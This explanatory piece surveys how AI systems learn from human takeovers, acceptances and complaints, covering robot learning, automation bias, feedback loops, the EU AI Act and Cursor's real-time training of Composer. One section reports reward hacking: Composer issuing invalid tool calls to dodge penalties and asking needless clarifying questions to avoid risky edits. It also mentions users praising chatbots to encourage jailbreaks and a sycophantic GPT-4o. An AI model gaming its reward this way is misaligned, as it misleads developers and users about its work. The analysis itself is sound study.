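An operator's inattention weakens the evidence from silence much more than the evidence from takeovers. Suppose 20% of the grid assistant's remedies are bad, and an attentive operator stops 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the others. A takeover raises the chance that a remedy was bad to 82%, while silence lowers it to 2.6%. If the operator looks away half the time, they stop half as many remedies of each kind. A takeover still raises the chance to 82%, but silence lowers it only to 12%.

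Operators may also hold back on purpose. In the robot experiments in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), operators had instructions not to step in the first time they saw a severe error, but to let the robot explore until time ran out. A learner that treated the lack of intervention as approval would have labelled the whole failed attempt as good enough.

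### A second too late

Even an attentive person needs time to react. The real robot arm in the RLIF experiments took ten actions a second, in attempts lasting up to five seconds. If the arm makes an error at step 20 and the person takes over immediately, the penalty falls on that step. If they take over a second later, at step 31, the penalty falls on step 30, ten steps after the error.

Reinforcement learning spreads the penalty to earlier actions. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, an action ten steps earlier receives about 90% of the penalty (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If that action was the error, its value falls, but so do the values of the nine actions in between, even if the robot was already correcting itself. Over many attempts, the learner can find out which action led to the takeovers, because they will be common after the error and rare without it, but it will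 need more takeovers to do so.

Spencer and colleagues mark several steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 steps for their car because that was how far ahead it planned, which they considered more important than the driver's reaction time. In the example with the one-second delay, a 15-step window would include the error at step 20 and four harmless steps before it. A five-step window would miss the error, so the learner would record it as approved.

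Longer delays are harder to handle. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars. The researchers asked the supervisors to be more tolerant as the cars improved, but delays also arose when people didn't react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

In their method, the supervisor rates how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "too late to prevent a crash". The method then ranks a stretch of driving that led to a takeover below one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the one with the takeover. In effect, it uses a small amount of explicit feedback to interpret an implicit signal.

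| Method, on a simulated four-lane highway | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means "good enough" | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Delay-aware method | 34% | 928 |
| The same, without extra unsupervised driving data | 50% | 833 |
| The same, with the requested delay instead of the reported one | 58% | 706 |

The version that treated the absence of a takeover as approval drove fastest and failed every time, even though Zhu and colleagues had not counted the last 30 steps before a takeover as approved. They attribute this result to an overly optimistic estimate of which situations were safe. The method did better when the researchers asked about the actual delay than when it relied on the tolerance they had requested.

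The advantage was smaller at an intersection, where 40% of runs with the delay-aware method failed, compared with 44% and 45% for the other two. About half of the runs completed the turn with each method. The researchers also measured the effect of delay by itself, using a program to supervise a simulated humanoid. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. All of these tests were in simulation, where a late takeover has no real consequences.

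### What makes people take over?

RLIF's simulated supervisors compare the robot's current action with a better one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether real people do this. Eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks that involved lifting, moving and fitting objects. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

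The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of each situation and action. Because the only reward was for finishing the task, a situation's value showed roughly how close the robot was to success. The robot's actions had almost the same relative value in situations where people took over as in those where they didn't. But recent progress differed, with takeovers tending to come after the situation's value had stopped rising or had fallen.

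This agrees with an earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which found that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck in the task, and to hand back control once it is through. Penalizing the robot's last action before a takeover therefore often means penalizing an action that was no worse than usual.

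Progress is still a weak predictor of individual takeovers. On held-out data, a rule based on progress over the previous few steps identified 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. But only 17.5% of the progress rule's alarms were correct, compared with 11% for the other rule and 8% for random guessing. According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instruction may have contributed to the result.

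The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. A method that ranks the person's action above the robot's, as in the paired training described earlier, would therefore have ranked 30% to 48% of pairs the wrong way round. After a typical correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations that people gave separately. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start.

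These figures depend on the reference policy, which may have learned only one way to do each task. If the policy grasps an object from the left and a person grasps it from the right, the person's action may score badly even though it would have worked. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain why the robots' final policies often disagreed with the corrections. These differences also make it a bad idea to copy corrections exactly, because a robot that mixes two good strategies may fail at both.

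### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

The Q-OIL method uses a person's correction as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for actions similar to the person's, so it explores them more. It also gets a reward for finishing the task, which determines in the long run whether those actions were good.

A simple bonus for each corrected step would backfire, because the robot would learn to make mistakes in order to get corrected. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, each corrected step earns 0.1, and a takeover lasts ten steps. With a discount rate of 0.99, the bonuses add up to about 0.96. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes future rewards back to earlier actions, so the mistake that caused the takeover would gain about 0.95, almost as much as finishing the task.

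Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two *critics*, neural networks that each estimate how much reward will follow an action. Training moves their estimates towards these targets:

Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The reward r is for the task, and the bonus b applies only to steps the person controlled. Both critics take their estimate of future reward from the task critic, which never includes the bonus. In the example, each corrected step gets a bonus of 0.1 and the mistake gets no bonus.

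The policy learns from the optimistic critic and, to a small extent, from imitating the corrections. As the robot improves and takeovers become rare, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the training data, so the bonus loses influence. In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, larger bonuses reduced performance.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates. HG-DAgger made some progress, but copying poor corrections limited it. RLIF failed to learn within the available steps, as did HIL-SERL, an existing method that adds corrections to an ordinary reinforcement learner's data. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

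In two harder tasks, a two-armed robot started from a pretrained policy. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL successfully poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, against three for the competing method. With Q-OIL, people controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps in the bottle task and 11% in the pouring task, compared with 25% and 24% for the competing method.

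The pouring result could easily be due to chance, and only one person supervised the three tasks on the single real arm. Eight experienced participants, all working in simulation, also can't represent everyone who might supervise a robot. The finding that corrections are often poor is based on much more data than the comparison between methods, and it held for every participant.

### How closely to follow an unreliable operator

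A learner could copy some corrections more closely than others. In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues presented a method that measures how consistently people act in each situation. When picking up a decorative knot, for example, operators all moved in much the same way, but when hanging it on a small hook they varied a lot. The method trains the policy to minimise

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

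where π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the average human action and Q estimates the task reward to come. The weight λ(s) rises when the robot strays further from the human average than the spread of human actions allows, and falls when it stays within that range. The robot therefore imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies more on the task reward where they aren't.

Across eight tasks with real robots, the method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it reached a stable 100% after an hour. HG-DAgger did well at first, but its success rate dropped to 40% as it copied more clumsy corrections.

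In another test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each supervised a robot pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to finish the task and the unskilled one 125. The new method's success rate stayed at around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, with a confidence interval that extended down to 40%. Because there were only two operators, the test illustrates how skill affects learning more than it measures the effect.

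Operators can be consistently wrong, as the experts who shared a bias were. If they all wait too long before switching a substation, the learner will initially copy the delay. The task reward can correct this later if it penalizes waiting.

### Why the task reward matters

Zhao and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using the task of closing a bin. Without imitation, the robot learned the task about as well but took roughly 13 minutes longer. Without the task reward, it had some success after ten minutes but ended up much worse. With a fixed weight on imitation, it learned quickly, then declined as more poor corrections came in. Together with the Q-OIL results, this is good evidence that noisy takeovers speed up learning when a separate task reward can correct them.

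A learner with a task reward may not need many takeovers. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) replaced most human corrections with automatic ones, and people controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. But someone still has to supply the task reward. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a classifier used camera images to detect whether the robot had succeeded, and operators corrected its errors with a foot pedal.

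For a robot closing a bin, success is easy to define and covers nearly everything that matters. The grid assistant could be rewarded in a similar way for keeping line 7 within its limit at low cost. But suppose the operator stops it from switching substation 5 because a repair crew is working there. Switching would have relieved the line at low cost, so a reward based on load and cost would score the takeover as a poor correction, and the assistant would gradually learn to ignore it.

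## What happens when people choose among the AI's own suggestions?

The company could avoid takeovers by going back to an assistant that only proposes remedies. The learner then gives each proposal a reward of 1 if the operator accepts it and 0 if not. The next version makes more proposals of the kind that operators accepted, operators choose among those, and their choices train the version after that. But operators now see the assistant's proposal before deciding, so their acceptance partly reflects the assistant's judgement. Because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, operators accept some mistaken proposals, which the learner then rewards.

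### Rewards for wrong suggestions

Suppose 70% of the assistant's suggestions are right. The operator accepts 60% of all suggestions without checking, and judges the other 40% with 80% accuracy. Then

P(accept | right) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92

P(accept | wrong) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

Wrong suggestions earn a reward 68% of the time. An acceptance raises the probability that a suggestion was right only from 70% to 76%. A rejection is much more informative, lowering that probability from 70% to 37%, but rejections make up only 15% of the log.

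Right suggestions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so if the operator is equally good at spotting every kind of mistake, a learner with enough data will come to favour the right ones. But some mistakes are harder to spot. If the operator recognises a particular mistake only 20% of the time when they check, they accept it 92% of the time overall, exactly as often as a right suggestion, so more data would not help the learner avoid it.

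A company that judges its assistant by the acceptance rate can also mistake an operator's carelessness for an improvement in the model. In the example, the operator accepts 85% of suggestions. If a better model gets 90% of its suggestions right, acceptance rises to 90%. If the model stays the same but the operator starts accepting 80% of suggestions unchecked, acceptance rises to 92%. Training for acceptance therefore favours anything that improves the suggestions or reduces checking, including a confident tone that discourages operators from checking.

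The company could correct for this if it knew how often operators accept right and wrong suggestions. It could measure both rates in drills that include deliberately wrong suggestions, and then calculate

share of suggestions that are right = (acceptance rate − 0.68) / (0.92 − 0.68)

For an acceptance rate of 84.8%, the formula gives the correct answer, 70%. But it becomes inaccurate if operators' habits change after the drill. If they start accepting 70% of suggestions unchecked, the formula gives 86%, and if they accept 80% unchecked, it gives an impossible 102%.

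### How far do people rely on advice?

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, some saw it only after making a first choice, and some had no help. Another group had a random mix of all three. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

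The table gives results from the second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks. A second-best medicine counted as half right.

| When participants saw the advice | Accuracy without / with clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Immediately | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| After a first choice | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

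Advice helped people under time pressure the most, and they did much worse without it. But when they saw it immediately, they also followed 59% of the poor recommendations, significantly more than people who weren't under time pressure. A learner trained on acceptances would have counted all the poor recommendations they followed as good advice. The 59% figure overstates how often people trusted the advice blindly, since half of the poor recommendations were for medicines that worked, and some participants would have made the same mistakes without advice.

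In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure, and the rise from 51% to 56% was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked under time pressure, they kept working fast after it was removed. If operators do the same, actions logged during a calm period may still reflect habits from a busy period earlier that day.

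People who often followed poor advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. A learner could therefore give less weight to acceptances by operators who rarely catch mistakes in drills.

Trained professionals under time pressure can also benefit from imperfect advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers limited time to decide whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to decide correctly with a display that summarised the patient's information and made a recommendation than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view and could use the recommendation to check it. A click on a recommendation would still not show whether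 a participant had compared it with their own view.

How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than the others, who only had to mark them. The effect was weak, and the group also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. The effect could be larger in a control room, where accepting a suggestion takes one click and finding another remedy may take minutes.

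Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by knowing the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to people who didn't know a particular rule, and only 21% accepted it. People accepted errors about the rules 69% of the time, so a learner rewarded for acceptance would score such errors far above that correct figure.

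Participants who saw three wrong figures from the AI at the start were about as accurate afterwards as those who saw three right ones. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference either. Participants with a more negative attitude towards AI caught more errors.

Asking several people doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion first. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) warns that showing people an AI's labels can anchor their judgements and remove meaningful disagreement from the data. That also weakens the earlier method of trusting experts' decisions where they agree, because operators who all accept the same bad proposal will appear to have reached a consensus.

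### The top of the list

When the assistant offers several remedies, their order affects which one the operator picks. Search engines have the same problem, called *position bias*: a result gets more clicks near the top of the page, partly because more people see it there. A simple model is

P(click) = θₖ · r

where θₖ is the probability that a person looks at position k, and r is the probability that they click on the result once they see it. The learner wants to know r. It can correct for position by counting each click as 1/θₖ clicks, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*. On average, a result then scores θₖ · r / θₖ = r, wherever it appeared.

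Suppose the panel lists switching first and a battery third in 100 alerts. Operators look at the first position 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time. They choose switching 45 times and the battery 24 times, so switching looks almost twice as good. Weighting divides each count by how often operators look at that position, which gives switching a score of 45 / 0.9 = 50 and the battery 24 / 0.3 = 80. These scores mean that operators chose the battery in 80% of the cases where they saw it, compared with 50% for switching.

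Engineers can estimate the θ values by occasionally shuffling the list of remedies. If the same remedy gets three times as many clicks in first place as in third, operators are probably three times as likely to look at first place. Shuffling should be safe as long as every remedy on the list would work and the operator has time to read the whole list.

The correction becomes unreliable when people rarely look at a position in the list. If operators look at the tenth remedy only 1% of the time, one accidental click on it counts as 100 clicks. A remedy that never appears gets no clicks to weight. The model also assumes that people judge each remedy separately, but an operator who sees both switching and the battery will choose only one.

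Weighting also doesn't correct for automation bias. In the opening example, the operator accepted 92% of right suggestions and 68% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.35. Among the suggestions the operator checked, the ratio was 4. If right and wrong suggestions appeared in the same position, weighting would multiply both acceptance rates by the same number and leave the ratio at 1.35.

### Labels that the model has influenced

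An AI's output can change both the person's choice and the recorded outcome. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Clinicians switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. The next version of the model trains on that record and becomes more confident that similar patients will die.

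Researchers used about 31,000 hospital records to simulate how a model's predictions can corrupt the data it later learns from. The model predicted which patients would die within 48 hours, and the researchers updated it with each year's new data. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true, so the results don't show how real clinicians would respond. When the initial model wrongly predicted death for 20% of surviving patients, the largest neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model because it could fit the false labels more closely. A hospital might not notice, since a model can appear stable or even seem to improve when judged by records it has corrupted. Testing the model beforehand with its predictions hidden from clinicians would not reveal the problem either, because nobody would act on them.

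Adam and colleagues also simulated people who stopped a random half of the false predictions from coming true. The model then deteriorated less than one that made half as many false predictions with nobody correcting them. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the random corrections removed errors of every kind, while the other model's stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. This is encouraging for human review, but Beck and colleagues' participants mainly missed the errors that required understanding to catch, rather than a random sample.

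The false labels were hard to find afterwards. On one of two datasets, none of the automatic methods found them more reliably than chance. The best remedy was to leave out every new case in which the model had predicted the bad outcome. This also discards good data, and on the grid it would remove the alerts where the assistant's advice matters most.

Correct predictions can also make the log misleading. If the assistant warns that line 7 will overload and the operator prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem, in which a risk score prompts people to act and a replacement trained on the results is badly calibrated.

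Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the effect for CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining with different rates of successful intervention. Each retraining made the model less than 2% worse at ranking patients by risk, but the losses added up. The estimated effect at this hospital was still much milder than in the worst-case simulation. Leaving patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate out of the retraining data could reduce the losses.

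Another approach, suggested by Adam and colleagues, is to record clinicians' opinions before and after they see the prediction, for a small random sample of patients. In a control room, the assistant could occasionally wait until the operator had chosen a remedy before showing its own. The first choice would be free of the assistant's influence, and any change would show how strong that influence was. But this takes longer. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure needed 55 seconds per puzzle when the advice came after their own first answer, compared with 41 when it came before. It would be safer for the assistant to wait only when the deadline is far off.

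### A new coding model every five hours

Programmers provide acceptance data on a huge scale. Cursor's code editor has a Tab feature that suggests what to type next, and the company trains the underlying model on which suggestions people accept. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reconstruction of this method. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if they make another edit or don't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads carefully for eleven seconds before accepting therefore gives a negative signal, while one who accepts without reading gives a positive one. This method treats no response as rejection, whereas some of the robot methods treated it as approval.

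RLinf reported that a small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 after training. But another AI model supplied the scores because the team had too few real users, so the result is not evidence about learning from which suggestions people accept.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly so that the training data come from nearly the same model it is updating, which makes learning easier and reduces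 the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The main advantage over training in a simulator is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate the user, which is harder than simulating a computer. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

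Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence than whether the user accepted it, because people may delete bad code once it causes trouble. But code that nobody examines also stays. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or margins of error, and both measures depend on users' reactions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the code was more often correct. The improvements are small, though they could add up over many cycles.

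Such rapid updates may also miss problems that emerge slowly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may take months to surface. In the hospital simulation and a similar one with income data, frequent updates did more damage when each update discarded older data. That result may not apply to Cursor, which uses a different kind of training, but the company would need an older, independent check to find out.

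### Two ways to avoid a bad score

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal without serving the signal's purpose. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's training.

Composer uses "tool calls" to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalized. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

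In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a lower score by not writing risky code. Some questions are useful, but the reward function never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

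A grid assistant could fail in the same way. If the learner scores only the proposals that operators accept or reject, the assistant can avoid bad scores by proposing nothing at difficult overloads. The training data would need to include every alert, with a penalty for making no proposal when one would have helped. The penalty must be low enough that the assistant still leaves decisions to the operator when it should.

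### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from real use, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulator, a hack just raises the model's score. Real users want to get their work done, so they will object to a hack, and their objections serve as bug reports.

That is plausible for failures that users notice quickly and dislike. Someone who asked for an edit and got a pointless question will probably complain or try again. But neither of the two cases shows users catching the problem. Cursor's monitoring revealed the excess questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the broken calls. The broken calls may well have annoyed users, but the training system discarded the evidence, and users' objections only help if they reach the reward function or an engineer.

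The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", so that a higher reward means a better model. That assumption fails when a model hacks the reward. Users may reward a hack that they like, as they probably did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, or one that they can't detect. For example, they may accept and keep code that runs but contains a subtle flaw. Simulators have an advantage here because engineers can add hidden tests and compare the results with the reward. A company that learns from real users can do this too, and Cursor's checks before each release partly serve that purpose.

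Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A finished result better shows whether the work was useful, but it also gives users more to check at once, so they could accept a larger share of it without checking.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, addresses both automation bias and feedback loops. Under Article 14, providers must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can remain aware, "as appropriate and proportionate", of the tendency to rely too much on its output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. The article sets no limit on how often people may accept wrong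 advice.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments support that concern, since clocks on the screen made people follow more poor advice and having to enter a correction made them miss more errors. A warning about automation bias would not remove the clocks or the need to enter corrections.

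Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. An assistant that trains on operators' acceptances of its own proposals closely fits this description of a feedback loop.

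Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

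Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, but the grid assistant may not count as one. Under the 2026 regulation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the provider determines this purpose. Systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance don't qualify. A provider that sells the assistant as protection against damaging overloads would probably have to comply with Articles 14 and 15, but could argue that it doesn't have to if it sells the same software as a convenience for operators.

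## What do chatbots and feeds learn from users' behaviour?

If a grid operator accepts a bad remedy, the line stays overloaded and somebody will probably notice. People who chat with an assistant or scroll through posts often have no task that could fail so visibly. Companies still record these users' behaviour, and they collect far more data than any control room does. Those records might show how to make a system more useful, or only how to keep people using it.

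### Complaints in chat logs

If a user asks a chatbot for a chart and then writes, "Could you label the y-axis?", the follow-up is between an action and explicit feedback. The user wants a better chart and isn't trying to rate the chatbot, but does tell it what was missing. An operator who clicks on a remedy isn't addressing the system or identifying what was missing.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback in users' messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a free service whose users shared their conversations in return for access. In the 109 conversations that the researchers annotated in full, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was complaints, corrections and requests for more, and praise was rare.

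Praise was also a risky signal. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to break its safety rules, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it. A learner that rewarded every praised answer would also reward the answers to those requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite each answer that users had complained about twice, once using only the original request and once also using the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewrites of one kind or the other. Both kinds of rewrite benefit from the stronger model's skill, so comparing the results of training on each shows what the complaint adds.

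| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench score, without / with the complaint | WildBench score, without / with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow their instructions less closely.

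The training data were also noisy because GPT-4o mini identified the complaints. In the fully annotated conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback. The experiment therefore tests what a company could extract automatically with that model, which may be much less than the complaints contain.

### Do AI judges miss the improvement?

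GPT-4 scored the answers on both benchmarks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that AI judges overlook the problems that feedback fixes. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant errors in them. For example, it might remove the condition from a database command, so the command deletes all users instead of only inactive ones. The second model also wrote a complaint explaining how to fix each error.

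A larger and a smaller model then revised the answers with and without the complaint, and a third model checked whether the error was gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Finally, an AI judge that saw the question but not the complaint compared the two revisions. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't.

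| Model and type of complaint | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did worst on errors that were hard for AI models to fix unaided. When the larger model acted as judge, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could have fixed by itself, and 72% of the time for errors it needed the complaint to fix. Judges also seemed to favour changes of style over corrections of content.

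The results for planted errors are convincing, since the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human checkers largely agreed with the automatic check (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. That test also measured whether the revision did what the user had requested, which favours a model that has read the request.

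Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out complaints that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions wanting a vegan one. Their filter kept about 48% of the complaints. Liu and colleagues used no such filter, so their models may have learned to apply some people's personal wishes to everyone.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a model can use a complaint to repair the answer it refers to. They trained no models, and a model that can repair one answer won't necessarily give better answers to new questions. GPT-4 judged both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so biased judging can't easily explain why complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. It might explain part of the difference, since judges miss more corrections on harder questions.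 A better test would be to train a model on complaints and then give it tasks that can be scored without a judge, such as writing programs that are checked with hidden tests.

The smaller model fixed 49% of the planted errors without any complaint, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when the complaint named the problem, and 81% when it also explained the solution. An operator who rejects a proposal without comment gives roughly the same signal as a complaint that says only that something is wrong.

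### What a mouse reveals

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers tested whether mouse movements could make up for the missing ratings. Online workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice and, in 695 comparisons, said which of two side-by-side answers they preferred. With the workers' consent, the website recorded the mouse position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking.

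Models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse movements and gaze reached 64%, compared with 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. People tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to read further into them. The 64% is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested on. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%.

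They then trained eight small language models to favour the answers that each method predicted people would prefer. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Where the preferences came from | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Predicted from text | 0.12 |
| Predicted with gaze | 0.11 |
| Predicted with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
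| Predicted with mouse | 0.35 |

Training on preferences predicted from mouse movements alone produced the largest gain, but this doesn't show that mouse movements are better training data than stated preferences, because Chang and colleagues used different training methods for the two. The predictions came with a level of confidence, which the training method used to give more weight to clear preferences. The stated choices had no such measure. The most accurate predictions also didn't produce the largest gain, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the gaze data. In a small check covering 30 questions and one model, human raters preferred the answers after training on mouse and gaze data, but they didn't see answers from the version trained on mouse data alone.

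The gain from the mouse data was 0.22 points for short answers and 0.43 for long ones. While someone reads a short answer, the pointer can rest anywhere, but to read a long one they have to move it into the text box and scroll, which reveals how far they have read. A model trained on this signal could learn to write longer answers, but here the trained models' answers were about 11% shorter than before.

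This experiment used reading time only to help predict which answer people said they preferred. Social media companies often use time and clicks more directly, ranking posts by how likely people are to interact with them.

### More time, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how learning from users' behaviour can go wrong even if a company only wants its users to be happy. In the paper's model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each post, the impulsive side automatically moves on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the deliberate side decides whether to stay.

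Each post costs the user W, the value of what they could have done with the time. It is worth v to the deliberate side, but only until that side has had enough. After each post, it still wants more with probability q. Then

average posts per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

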